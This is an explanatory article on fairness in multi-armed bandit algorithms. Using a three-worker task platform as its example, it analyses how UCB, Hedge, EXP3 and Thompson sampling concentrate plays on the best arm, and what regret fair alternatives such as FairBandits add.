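# Fairness in bandit algorithms: why UCB, Hedge and EXP3 favour the most rewarding arm, and what fairer algorithms cost

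## The bandit problem, regret, and whose fairness is at stake

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs are unknown in advance, sees what each chosen option pays, and tries to earn as much as possible in total. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them has to decide where each coin goes. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the original motivation to a 1933 paper by Thompson, who had clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for the next patient. Websites face the same problem when they choose which article, advertisement or song to show the next visitor. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, lists many other uses, including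 pricing, internet routing and assigning tasks to workers on crowdsourcing platforms.

That last use is a good running example because the options are people. *BanditQ* (Sinha, 2023) describes a platform that keeps a fixed percentage of every payment. If the platform only maximised revenue, it would send most jobs to its best performers and ignore the rest, who may then leave.

Suppose the platform has three workers, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Tasks arrive one at a time, and each goes to one worker. Each worker is an arm, each assignment is a pull, and each task is a round; T is the number of rounds. The reward is 1 if the client accepts the work and 0 if not. In the long run, clients accept 80 per cent of Ana's work, 78 per cent of Ben's and 60 per cent of Cleo's. These averages are the arms' mean rewards, written μ, and the platform does not know them at the start. The highest mean, μ*, is Ana's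 0.80. An arm's gap, written Δ, is how far its mean falls below μ*, so Ben's gap is 0.02 and Cleo's is 0.20.

A worker's exposure share can mean the fraction of all tasks that goes to that worker or the probability that the worker gets one particular task. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines exposure in the second way. The two can differ. For example, if a platform strictly alternates between Ana and Ben, each gets half the tasks, but Ben's chance of getting any single task is either zero or one.

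The platform learns only from the results of the tasks it assigns. If clients reject Cleo's first three tasks, that may be bad luck, since a worker with her true success rate would fail all three about one time in sixteen. Sending her more tasks to find out is called exploration, and sending the next task to whoever looks best so far is called exploitation. Exploration usually reduces reward now but gives the platform information it can use later, and most of the theory is about how much to explore.

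### What regret measures

The standard yardstick is a platform that knew from the start who was best and gave that worker everything. The shortfall against it is best-arm regret:

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here a₁ is the arm pulled in round 1, a₂ the arm pulled in round 2, and so on. The formula uses mean rewards, so a run of fussy clients does not itself add to the regret. The algorithm's choices still depend on chance, so theorems usually bound the expected value of R(T).

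Each pull of an arm adds that arm's gap to the regret, so the total is each arm's gap times its number of pulls, summed over the arms. If Ana gets 9,000 of 10,000 tasks, Ben 700 and Cleo 300, the regret is 700 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.20 = 74 accepted tasks, out of the 8,000 that Ana would have delivered on average if she had done every task.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round falls to zero as T grows. Its total regret may keep rising forever, as long as it rises more slowly than T. In the long run, a platform using such an algorithm earns as much per task as it would by giving every task to its best worker. A platform that splits its tasks evenly between Ana and Ben loses 0.01 per task, or 1.25 per cent of the achievable reward, for as long as it runs, so the even split is not a no-regret algorithm. Any no-regret algorithm must eventually push Ben's share of the tasks towards zero,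 although his work is nearly as good as Ana's.

The promise also does not cover how losses are spread across the people served. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and the best drug has a mean reward of 0.80. A total regret of 100 could mean that every patient got a drug with a mean reward of 0.79, or that 125 patients got a drug that does nothing and the other 9,875 got the best one. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) notes more generally that low average regret does not guarantee fair outcomes across rounds.

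### How rewards arise, and what the algorithm sees

So far each worker has had a fixed success rate. Theorists call such rewards stochastic, meaning that each one is drawn independently from a fixed distribution for its arm. But real workers tire and improve, and clients change their minds. The adversarial model drops these assumptions and allows any sequence of rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare it to a rigged casino whose owner sets each machine's payout at every step, perhaps with malice. Arms have no mean rewards in this model, so regret compares the algorithm with the single arm that would have earned the most over the whole run.

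When an adversary sets the rewards, a predictable algorithm can fail in every round. Suppose a platform assigns tasks to two workers, and the adversary can work out who will get the next one. Each time, the adversary makes that worker fail and the other succeed. The platform earns nothing, although one of the workers would have succeeded on at least half the tasks if given all of them. Algorithms for adversarial rewards therefore choose at random, with probabilities that shift as results come in. EXP3 is the standard example.

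Feedback is separate from rewards. An investor who buys one stock still sees at the close how every other stock did, which is called full information. A news site learns only whether the visitor clicked on the headline it showed, which is called bandit feedback. The task platform also gets bandit feedback. Hedge, a relative of EXP3, is built for full information.

The follow-the-leader rule always chooses the arm with the best average so far. With stochastic rewards and full information, its regret stays below a constant however long it runs, according to *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018). With bandit feedback, its regret grows in proportion to T. For example, suppose each of the three workers starts with one task. Ana fails hers with probability 0.2, and at least one of Ben and Cleo succeeds with probability 0.91. If both happen, Ana's average is zero and another worker's stays above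 zero, so Ana never gets another task. In about 18 per cent of runs, a single failure therefore permanently excludes the best worker.

The usual remedy is to attach a margin of error to each arm's average reward. For an arm with n pulls, Slivkins uses a margin of √(2 ln T / n), where ln is the natural logarithm, and calls it the confidence radius. The average plus or minus this radius is the arm's confidence interval. For a fixed number of pulls, the interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴, which is practically always. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives each task to the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, so a worker who has had few tasks can still be chosen.

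These intervals shrink slowly. With T = 10,000, the radius of a worker's interval is still 0.43 after 100 tasks. Separating Ana's interval from Cleo's takes roughly 1,850 tasks per worker, and separating it from Ben's takes about 184,000 per worker. Because only 10,000 tasks are available, they cannot establish that Ana is better than Ben at this standard of proof.

### Reading log T and √T

Regret bounds nearly always take one of two forms. Some grow like the logarithm of T, with a multiplier that depends on the gaps, while others grow like the square root of T and hold whatever the gaps are. When the number of tasks T rises a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, ln T rises by half and √T rises tenfold. Both kinds of bound count as no-regret because they grow more slowly than T.

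Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give explicit regret bounds for EXP3 and UCB. For EXP3 with K arms, the bound is √(2TK ln K). For UCB, it is a sum over the inferior arms of 2α ln T / Δ plus a small constant, where α is a tuning parameter, set to 3 here. The table compares these bounds with two fixed ways of handing out the tasks.

| Regret with Ana, Ben and Cleo | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
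| ln T, for scale | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| √T, for scale | 100 | 1,000 |
| EXP3, at most | 257 | 2,567 |
| UCB, at most | 3,045 | 4,565 |
| Half to Ana, half to Ben | 100 | 10,000 |
| Everything to Cleo | 2,000 | 200,000 |

The UCB bound for 10,000 tasks guarantees nothing, since sending every task to the worst worker would lose only 2,000. The bound is so large because it divides by Ben's gap, which is tiny. UCB's bound grows logarithmically, so it eventually becomes smaller than EXP3's (at a hundred million tasks the bounds are about 6,100 for UCB and 25,700 for EXP3), but with a near-tie this takes many tasks. These are upper bounds, and actual regret may be far lower. Splitting tasks evenly between Ana and Ben, which ignores the data, loses less over 10,000 tasks than either bound allows, but by a million tasks its steady loss of 0.01 per task adds up to more than either bound.

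Neither growth rate can be improved much. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically for any algorithm that does well on every problem with fixed gaps. Slivkins shows that when the gaps are not fixed, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem. UCB's gap-free bound had an extra logarithmic factor, which Audibert and Bubeck removed in 2009 by modifying the algorithm.

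Some papers report total regret and others divide it by T, so a total of order √(KT) and a per-round average of order √(K/T) are the same result.

### Who holds the claim

The platform's records can be arranged in a table with one row for each task and one column for each worker. Best-arm regret depends only on the grand total. People who object that the outcome is unfair are reading the table differently, and there are two natural ways to do so.

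One way to judge fairness is to read down the columns, where the arms are the people with a claim to fair treatment and the complaint is that Ben's column is almost empty. Wang and colleagues consider sellers, artists and writers, whose income depends on how often a site shows their work. In their example, a bandit algorithm promotes new albums on a front page, soon finds the one that draws the most clicks, and keeps showing it even if others are almost as good.

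The other way is along the rows, where each round is a person and the arms may be things with no interests, such as drugs. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, start from a trial in which round t is the t-th patient, and object that average welfare can be high even if the drugs were tested carelessly on the first patients. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, also treat every round as a different user. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, goes further and argues that because a trial happens only once, it should be judged by the sequence of treatments its patients actually received, not by an average over hypothetical reruns.

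Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, study users who keep coming back, as drivers do to a navigation app. In their simplest example, two users arrive one after the other, and each of two options has a quality drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that stays the same for both visits. The system tries one option on the first user, repeats it for the second if it scored at least 1/2, and otherwise switches. The expected quality is 1/2 for the first user and 5/8 for the second, because the system uses what it learned from the first user to choose for the second. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) distinguishes fairness among users met over time from fairness among several users who all receive the same choice at the same moment.

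Most of the early work studied fairness to the arms. Barman and colleagues remarked on this in 2022, and Ben-Porat and colleagues still found fairness to users relatively neglected in 2025. On the task platform, the interests of workers and clients can conflict. For every hundred tasks that go to Ben instead of Ana, clients accept two fewer on average. A rule that protects Ben therefore leaves some clients slightly worse off, while a rule designed only for the clients gives Ben no reason to stay.

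Fairness to the arms also makes best-arm regret a less suitable measure. If a rule reserves tasks for Ben and Cleo, best-arm regret grows in proportion to T even for an algorithm that follows the rule perfectly. Researchers therefore often use fair-benchmark regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy that obeys the rule.

Five definitions of fairness recur in this literature. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, require that an algorithm never favour a worse arm over a better one, even while it is still learning which is better. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, guarantee every arm a minimum fraction of the pulls. Sinha instead guarantees a minimum rate of reward, which he likens to a minimum wage. Wang and colleagues want each arm's exposure to be proportional to its merit,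 defined as some increasing function of its mean reward. Barman and colleagues focus on fairness to the people served, and replace the ordinary average of rewards across rounds with the geometric mean, which drops sharply when anyone fares very badly.

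## Why UCB, Hedge and EXP3 end up playing the best arm

Sinha, whose own algorithm guarantees each arm a rate of reward, calls UCB, Hedge and EXP3 "inherently unfair by design" because they aim to play the most rewarding arm as often as possible and ignore the rest. Sinha sees the same problem in wireless networks, where a scheduler that maximises total traffic may never serve users with poor reception.

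UCB, Hedge and EXP3 keep regret small, which requires concentrating on the best arm when mean rewards are fixed and different. None of them contains a rule against weaker arms. UCB adds a margin of error to each arm's average reward, while Hedge and EXP3 shift their probabilities a little after each result.

### What small regret implies

Write N(T) for the number of times an algorithm pulls a given arm in T rounds, and E for the average over all the ways a run could turn out. Expected best-arm regret is then

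E[R(T)] = sum over the arms of Δ · E[N(T)]

No term in this sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Dividing by T and by the arm's gap gives a ceiling on that arm's average exposure share:

E[N(T)] / T ≤ E[R(T)] / (T · Δ)

If regret per round falls to zero, so does the right-hand side for every arm with a fixed positive gap. The argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it applies to every no-regret algorithm.

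Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, so each pull of the weaker arm adds 0.1 to expected regret. EXP3's regret bound of √(2TK ln K) is 166.5 for 10,000 rounds, so EXP3 pulls the weaker arm at most 1,665 times on average, or in 17 per cent of rounds. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to 1.7 per cent.

The gap is in the denominator, so the ceiling rises as the gap shrinks. With a gap of 0.02, the weaker arm can still get up to 83 per cent of 10,000 rounds, which is hardly a restriction. With a gap of zero there is no ceiling, because every way of dividing pulls among tied arms has the same regret.

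### The pulls a weaker arm still gets

An algorithm that gave up on an arm for good could never find out that it had done so by mistake. Lai and Robbins worked out in 1985 how many pulls it takes to guard against this. Their theorem covers algorithms that do well on every problem, in the sense that the expected pulls of each inferior arm grow more slowly than any power of T. When rewards are 0 or 1, such an algorithm must eventually give an arm with mean μ an average of at least about

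ln T / kl(μ, μ*)

pulls, where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The quantity kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can separate a success rate of p from one of q. The closer the two rates, the smaller it is and the more pulls the arm gets.

Sébastien Bubeck's 2016 lecture notes, *Bandit theory, part I*, give a short argument for why the logarithm appears. After τ pulls of the doubtful arm, the chance of misjudging which arm is better is at least about e^(−τΔ²). Each of those pulls loses Δ in expected reward if the arm really is worse. If the arm is in fact better and the algorithm drops it, the loss is Δ in every remaining round. The total expected loss is therefore about Δτ + ΔT·e^(−τΔ²), which is smallest at τ = ln(TΔ²)/Δ².

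For arms with means of 0.6 and 0.5, kl is 0.0204, and the Lai–Robbins minimum for the worse arm is about 49 ln T pulls. That is 451 pulls in 10,000 rounds and 677 in a million, so the arm's share drops from 4.5 per cent to 0.07 per cent.

This is weak protection for an arm that represents a worker, and later algorithms have come closer to the minimum. According to the same notes, a version of UCB by Cappé, Garivier and colleagues reached it in 2013. When the gaps are fixed, an algorithm can lower its regret only by pulling inferior arms less often.

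### UCB

UCB1, the standard version of UCB, first pulls every arm once. After that it always pulls the arm with the highest index, which is the upper end of the arm's confidence interval. The index equals the arm's average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of times the arm has been pulled.

Every pull of an arm narrows that arm's own margin and so tends to lower its index. Meanwhile the slowly growing ln t raises the index of an arm left alone. As a result the indices stay close together. If the averages are near the true means, the margins must make up the difference between them:

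√(2 ln T / n_weak) − √(2 ln T / n_strong) = Δ

Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, proved that UCB's division of pulls between two arms converges to the solution of an equation equivalent to this one. For means of 0.6 and 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the solution is 877 pulls for the weaker arm and 9,123 for the stronger. Their margins are then 0.145 and 0.045, so both indices are 0.645.

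After a million rounds the weaker arm has been pulled 2,494 times, and its share of pulls has fallen from 8.8 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Over the next million rounds it would get about 200 more, or one in every 5,000. In the long run UCB1 gives it roughly 200 ln T pulls, four times the Lai–Robbins minimum. UCB1 therefore plays the weaker arm more than it has to, but far less than the textbook bound in Bubeck's notes, 2 + 8 ln T / Δ², which would allow 7,370 pulls in 10,000 rounds.

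Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, extended this kind of calculation to any number of arms. Their theorem assumes normally distributed noise, so it is only approximate for workers whose tasks either pass or fail. Applied to Ana, Ben and Cleo, with means of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60, the equation gives these shares:

| Tasks | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
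| 10,000 | 63% | 34% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 82% | 17% | 0.49% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 4.3% | 0.07% |

Ben still has a third of the work after 10,000 tasks, but he would have less than 0.1% after a hundred million. The regret at 10,000 tasks is about 125 accepted tasks. The upper bound in Bubeck's notes, 2 + 8 ln T / Δ for each inferior arm, is about 4,055.

Ben's case also shows that the Lai–Robbins formula can be inaccurate over short runs. It predicts that he would get 7,547 of the first 10,000 tasks, more than twice as many as UCB1 gives him. Han and colleagues proved that the formula describes UCB1's regret accurately only when the gaps are well above √(K ln T / T) times the noise level. For three arms, 10,000 rounds and a noise level of 1, which UCB1's margin assumes, that threshold is 0.053, and Ben's gap is only 0.02. At a million rounds the threshold falls to 0.006, and the formula becomes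 a reasonable guide.

### Hedge

Hedge gives every arm a weight, starting at 1. In each round it picks an arm at random, with probability proportional to the weights. It then observes the reward every arm would have given and multiplies each arm's weight by e^(−η·loss), where the loss is 1 minus the reward. The learning rate η controls how much each result changes the weights. A common choice for K arms and T rounds is √(8 ln K / T), which is 0.0235 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

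Because the multiplications compound, the ratio between two arms' weights depends only on the difference between their total rewards. If one arm's total is higher by D, its weight is e^(ηD) times the other's. An arm with mean 0.6 gains an average of 0.1 per round over an arm with mean 0.5, so D is about 100 after 1,000 rounds. The weaker arm's probability is then 8.7 per cent. It falls to 0.9 per cent after 2,000 rounds and to less than one in ten billion by the end of the run.

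These figures assume that each arm's total reward equals its expected value, but totals vary by chance from run to run. If the two arms' rewards are independent, the lead after 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 22. The weaker arm's chance of being played is 14 per cent if the lead is 78, one standard deviation below average, and 5 per cent if it is 122, one standard deviation above.

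Over the whole run, Hedge pulls the weaker arm about 294 times. This can be below the Lai–Robbins minimum of 451 because that minimum applies to bandit feedback, whereas Hedge observes the weaker arm's results without pulling it and so needs no exploration. The arm benefits because a late improvement would show up in the data at once, but it also gets less work because Hedge does not need to pull it in the meantime.

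The learning rate shrinks as T grows, so the weaker arm's probability falls more slowly in a longer run. In a run of a million rounds, it takes about 20,000 rounds to fall below 1 per cent, compared with about 2,000 in the shorter run. But 20,000 rounds are only 2 per cent of the longer run, and the arm's overall share drops from 2.9 per cent to 0.29 per cent.

### EXP3

EXP3 applies the same weighting to bandit feedback. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (Sato and Ito, 2025) sets out the modern form. After each pull, EXP3 estimates the chosen arm's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability it had given that arm, and it estimates every other arm's loss for that round as zero.

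Suppose an arm has a 0.1 probability of being pulled and would lose 1 if pulled. Its estimated loss is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is correct on average. But individual estimates are noisy, and when an arm's probability has fallen to 1 per cent, a single failure counts as a loss of 100.

EXP3 uses a smaller learning rate to cope with the noise, √(2 ln K / (KT)), which is 0.0083 in the two-arm example. If its estimates followed their averages, it would play the weaker arm with a probability of 30 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 16 per cent after 2,000. This probability falls more slowly than under Hedge, but for the same reason.

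The original EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, worked with rewards rather than losses and had one more ingredient. It mixed the weights with a uniform distribution, so that an arm's probability was

(1 − γ) · (its share of the weights) + γ/K

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the reward version needs this explicit exploration to avoid getting stuck on an inferior arm. A pull can only raise an arm's weight when the algorithm uses rewards, so an arm that gets ahead early is pulled more often and its weight grows further. When the algorithm uses losses, a pull can only lower the arm's weight, which raises the relative weight of the others, so the version that Sato and Ito describe omits the mixing.

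The mixing gives every arm a probability of at least γ/K, which acts as a floor. The standard tuning is γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)), where e is about 2.718. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, γ is 0.0090 and the floor is 0.45 per cent, which guarantees each arm at least 45 pulls on average. For a million rounds, the floor is only 0.045 per cent. The floor protects the algorithm against its own errors and shrinks as those errors do less harm, so a worker could not rely on it for a living. The modern version has no floor.

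### Near-ties under UCB

So far the gap has stayed fixed while the number of rounds grew. Real platforms have a limited number of rounds, and many of their arms have nearly equal average rewards. Kalvit and Zeevi studied this case by letting the gap shrink as the number of rounds grows, for two arms with rewards between 0 and 1.

They found that the dividing line is a gap of order √(ln T / T). If the gap is much larger, the better arm's share tends to 1. If it is much smaller, each arm's share tends to one half. In between, the split depends on the size of the gap relative to the line, and tilts smoothly towards the better arm as the gap grows. Solving their equation for UCB1 gives the weaker arm's share:

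| Gap | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 42% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 35% | 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 8.8% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 0.07% |

This weakens Sinha's charge as it applies to UCB. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB1 plays arms that differ by one percentage point almost equally often, without any fairness rule. The data cannot yet separate the arms, and the margin of error keeps leading the algorithm back to whichever arm it has played less. With enough data the near-equality disappears, and over a million rounds the same gap leaves the weaker arm with only 11 per cent of the plays.

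Kalvit and Zeevi also proved a result for more than two arms: if several arms tie for best and all the others are clearly worse, each tied arm ends up with an equal share of the plays. Their proof requires a large enough exploration margin, though they expect the result to hold more widely.

Individual runs approach these limits very slowly. The deviation shrinks roughly like √(ln ln T / ln T), which is 0.49 at 10,000 rounds and still 0.44 at a million, so the shares in the tables are best read as the centre of a wide spread. Kalvit and Zeevi suspect that this slow convergence led earlier researchers to conclude wrongly that UCB's split never settles.

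### Thompson sampling and identical arms

Thompson sampling, the method in Thompson's 1933 paper, chooses arms using random draws instead of a margin of error. For rewards of 0 or 1, it counts each arm's successes S and failures F. In each round it draws a random number for each arm from the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is given the counts so far. It pulls the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's counts. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even when its average is lower.

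The method had no general regret guarantee until 2012, when two research groups proved that its regret grows logarithmically for fixed gaps between the arms' average rewards. The regret argument therefore applies to it too, so a clearly weaker arm's share of plays falls to zero.

Kalvit and Zeevi ran UCB1 and Thompson sampling 20,000 times each on two arms with the same success rate, with 10,000 pulls per run. The first arm's share of the pulls clustered around one half under UCB1, but under Thompson sampling it could fall anywhere from almost none to almost all.

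They proved this for an extreme case, in which both arms always succeed. If the algorithm has pulled the first arm n₁ times and the second n₂ times, it pulls the first arm next with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2), so the arm with more pulls is more likely to get the next one. As a result, every possible split of the pulls is equally likely. In one run out of five, one arm gets less than a tenth of the pulls, even though the arms are identical.

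When both arms always fail, the chance of pulling the first arm is instead (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). This favours the arm with fewer pulls, so the split settles at one half. In the simulations, the distribution flattened quickly as the common success rate rose above zero. If that pattern holds, chance largely decides which of two equally good workers with a high acceptance rate gets the work.

Both arms have the same expected share of plays before the run starts, so the algorithm is fair if fairness is judged by expected shares. Kalvit and Zeevi set a stricter standard for platforms that hand out similar tasks to a pool of people. They argue that similar workers should get a similar volume of work in almost every run, not just on average.

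Their proof did not cover success rates between 0 and 1, or the more widely used version of Thompson sampling that draws from normal distributions. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, settled the normal version. In that version, an arm's number of pulls is predictable in the long run if the arm is inferior or is the only best arm. If several arms tie for best, their shares of the pulls stay random however long the run, and the distribution of those shares depends only on how many arms tie. There is still no complete account for rewards of 0 or 1.

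Han's result also shows that an inferior arm can get fewer pulls in a typical run than the Lai–Robbins minimum, which is an average over runs. Under the normal version of Thompson sampling, an inferior arm's pulls in a typical run follow 2σ² ln T / Δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, that is 461 pulls in 10,000 rounds, almost exactly the minimum. But if the algorithm draws from other distributions, the pulls in a typical run can grow as slowly as one likes. A few runs in which the algorithm pulls the inferior arm very often can keep the average from falling below the minimum.

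### What an even split among equals costs

Statisticians have done much of the recent work on how bandit algorithms distribute pulls, because ordinary confidence intervals are reliable when each arm's number of pulls is predictable. They call this property stability. *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data* (2025), for instance, studies how an arm's number of pulls and its average reward vary together under UCB. The results about tied arms are the useful ones for fairness.

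Stability conflicts with achieving the lowest possible regret. UCB1 is stable, but its worst-case regret exceeds the best achievable by a factor of order √(ln T). Audibert and Bubeck's 2009 algorithm MOSS removed this extra factor, but Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) showed in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* that MOSS and eight related algorithms are all unstable. MOSS lowers regret by reducing the margin of error for arms it has already pulled often, and drops the margin entirely once an arm has had more than T/K pulls, which leaves less to counteract the effect of chance.

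In *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that no algorithm whose regret stays below a constant times √T can be stable, and this includes EXP3. They trace this instability to the objective of maximising reward. When two arms tie for best, every division of pulls between them earns the same expected reward, so the objective gives no reason to prefer an even one.

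Their remedy adds a penalty to EXP3 that rises steeply as any arm's probability nears zero, which breaks the tie in favour of an even split. They tested it on three arms that each succeeded 70 per cent of the time, in 1,000 runs of 100,000 pulls, and each arm's share concentrated around one third. The modified algorithm's regret is larger than EXP3's by at most a power of ln T.

Similar fixes exist for Thompson sampling. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) widens the distributions from which the algorithm draws, and proves that two arms tied for best each get half of the pulls. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) attributes the effect to negative feedback. An arm that has fallen behind has a more uncertain average, and if the algorithm gives that uncertainty enough weight, the arm catches up. Han points out a drawback of the wider distributions, which is that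 clearly inferior arms get more pulls than the Lai–Robbins minimum.

Treating equally good arms equally therefore adds little regret compared with a fixed split between unequal arms, which loses a constant amount every round. The extra factor of √(ln T) in UCB1's worst-case regret is 3.0 at 10,000 rounds and 3.7 at a million. None of these fixes helps Ben, because he is slightly worse than Ana and they all still drive his share towards zero.

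### When rewards follow no fixed pattern

The regret argument depends on fixed gaps between the arms' average rewards. Adversarial rewards have no fixed gaps, so a regret guarantee against the best single arm does not by itself force an algorithm to concentrate its plays on one arm.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 0 in each of the next 5,000, while arm B does the reverse. Playing either arm in every round earns 5,000. An algorithm that tosses a fair coin in every round to choose an arm also earns 5,000 on average, so it has zero expected regret while splitting its pulls about evenly. An algorithm that switches from A to B at the halfway point also splits its pulls evenly, but it earns 10,000, twice as much as the best fixed arm.

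Hedge, with the learning rate used above, also earns 5,000 on average, so it has the same regret as the coin toss. But it gives B only about 59 of the 10,000 pulls, because its weights depend only on total rewards and B does not erase A's first-half lead until the last round. The regret guarantee neither requires nor prevents this near-exclusion, which comes from Hedge's update rule. If B were a worker who failed every task in the first half and succeeded at every task in the second, Hedge would still pass B over for nearly all of the second half.

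## Never favour a worse arm over a better one

One response is to accept this concentration. If clients prefer Ana's work, a platform that ends up sending her every task does not treat Ben unfairly, just as it is not unfair to a runner to come second in a race. On this view, the unfairness occurs earlier, while the algorithm is still learning who is better.

Suppose the platform has only Ana and Cleo, and clients have accepted 80 of Ana's 100 tasks and 6 of Cleo's 10. UCB1 adds a margin of 0.31 to Ana's average and 0.97 to Cleo's, because Cleo has done fewer tasks. Cleo's index is then 1.57 and Ana's is 1.11, so Cleo is certain to get the next task even though Ana is the better worker.

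Ana will get plenty of tasks later. But Joseph and colleagues consider loans, jobs and college places, where each arm is a category of applicants and each round brings new people. If a bank turns down a good applicant today to learn about a weaker one, the good applicant gains nothing when the bank later uses what it learned.

In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, a follow-up to the original work, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) counted such cases in a simulation. Ten applicants arrived in each of 10,000 rounds, and a version of UCB accepted everyone whose estimated quality plus margin was above zero. It rejected nearly 400 people, about one applicant in 250, in rounds where it accepted someone less qualified. In a second simulation, this happened more often to members of the majority group than to members of the minority, because UCB adds a larger margin for the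 kind of applicant it has seen less of. The applicants were artificial, so the rate for a real lender could be quite different.

### The rule

Joseph and colleagues call an algorithm δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round t and for every pair of arms i and j:

πᵢ(t) > πⱼ(t) only if μᵢ > μⱼ

Here πᵢ(t) is the probability that the algorithm pulls arm i in round t, given the results so far. The chance of even one violation in the whole run must be at most δ, say 0.05. This guarantee has to hold whatever the true means are, so an algorithm needs strong evidence that one arm is better than another before it favours that arm. Until then, it must pull both with the same probability.

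Giving every task to Ana, the best arm, satisfies the rule. The rule therefore never conflicts with the policy that maximises reward, and regret against the best arm is still a sensible measure, unlike under rules that reserve tasks for weaker arms. But an algorithm can break the rule while it is learning which arm is best. UCB1 can do so in round 1, when it pulls one arm with probability 1 without evidence about any of them.

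A weaker version requires only that arms with equal means get equal chances. It follows the principle, proposed by Dwork and colleagues in 2012, that similar people should be treated similarly. Everything that Joseph and colleagues proved, including how much regret their rule adds, also applies to the weaker version. Joseph and colleagues' rule is usually called meritocratic fairness, but *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses that name for a different idea, selecting arms in proportion to their merit.

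### Chained confidence intervals

The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues designed, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each arm's mean. In each round it takes these steps:

1. Find the arm whose interval has the highest upper end.
2. Collect every arm whose interval overlaps that one, then every arm whose interval overlaps one already in the collection, and so on until there are none left to add. These arms are chained.
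3. Pull one of the chained arms at random, all with equal probability.
4. Drop every other arm for good.

To see why overlap through a third arm matters, put a new worker, Dev, in Ben's place. Clients accept 70 per cent of his work. After 1,500 tasks each, with δ = 0.05 and averages equal to the true means, the intervals are:

| Worker | Average | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
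| Dev | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Cleo | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

Ana's whole interval lies above Cleo's, so the platform can already be confident that Ana is better, but it still has to give them equal chances. Dev may be as good as Ana, so Ana's chance can't exceed Dev's. Cleo may be as good as Dev, so Dev's chance can't exceed Cleo's. And Cleo's chance can't exceed Ana's, because Ana is better. All three conditions hold only if each worker's chance is one third.

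Ana's and Cleo's intervals separate after each has done about 1,000 tasks, but Dev's interval keeps them chained until each worker has done about 4,650, or about 14,000 tasks in all.

With Ben back in place of Dev, Cleo drops out after about 3,800 tasks. Ana and Ben then share the work equally until about task 295,000, when their intervals stop overlapping and Ana gets every task after that. The table compares this with UCB1, again assuming that the averages equal the true means.

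| | FairBandits, 10,000 tasks | UCB1, 10,000 tasks | FairBandits, 1,000,000 tasks | UCB1, 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 44% | 63% | 85% | 96% |
| Ben | 44% | 34% | 15% | 4.3% |
| Cleo | 13% | 2.9% | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| Regret (accepted tasks) | 340 | 125 | 3,200 | 1,000 |

So with three workers, the rule roughly triples the regret. Even over 10,000 tasks, the loss is 340 accepted tasks out of a possible 8,000.

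### The cost with many arms

Chains get longer as the number of arms K grows. After t rounds, each arm still in play has had about t/K pulls, so its interval is roughly √(K/t) wide. A chain of K such intervals can stretch K times as far, which means the worst arm still in play may be K·√(K/t) below the best. Adding this up over T rounds gives the bound that Joseph and colleagues proved in 2016, a regret of order

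√(K³T · ln(TK/δ))

Ordinary algorithms achieve regret of about √(KT), so the fair bound is larger by a factor of K, ignoring logarithms. UCB's bound becomes useful after on the order of K rounds, while the fair bound takes on the order of K³. With 100 arms, that means hundreds of rounds for UCB and millions for the fair algorithm.

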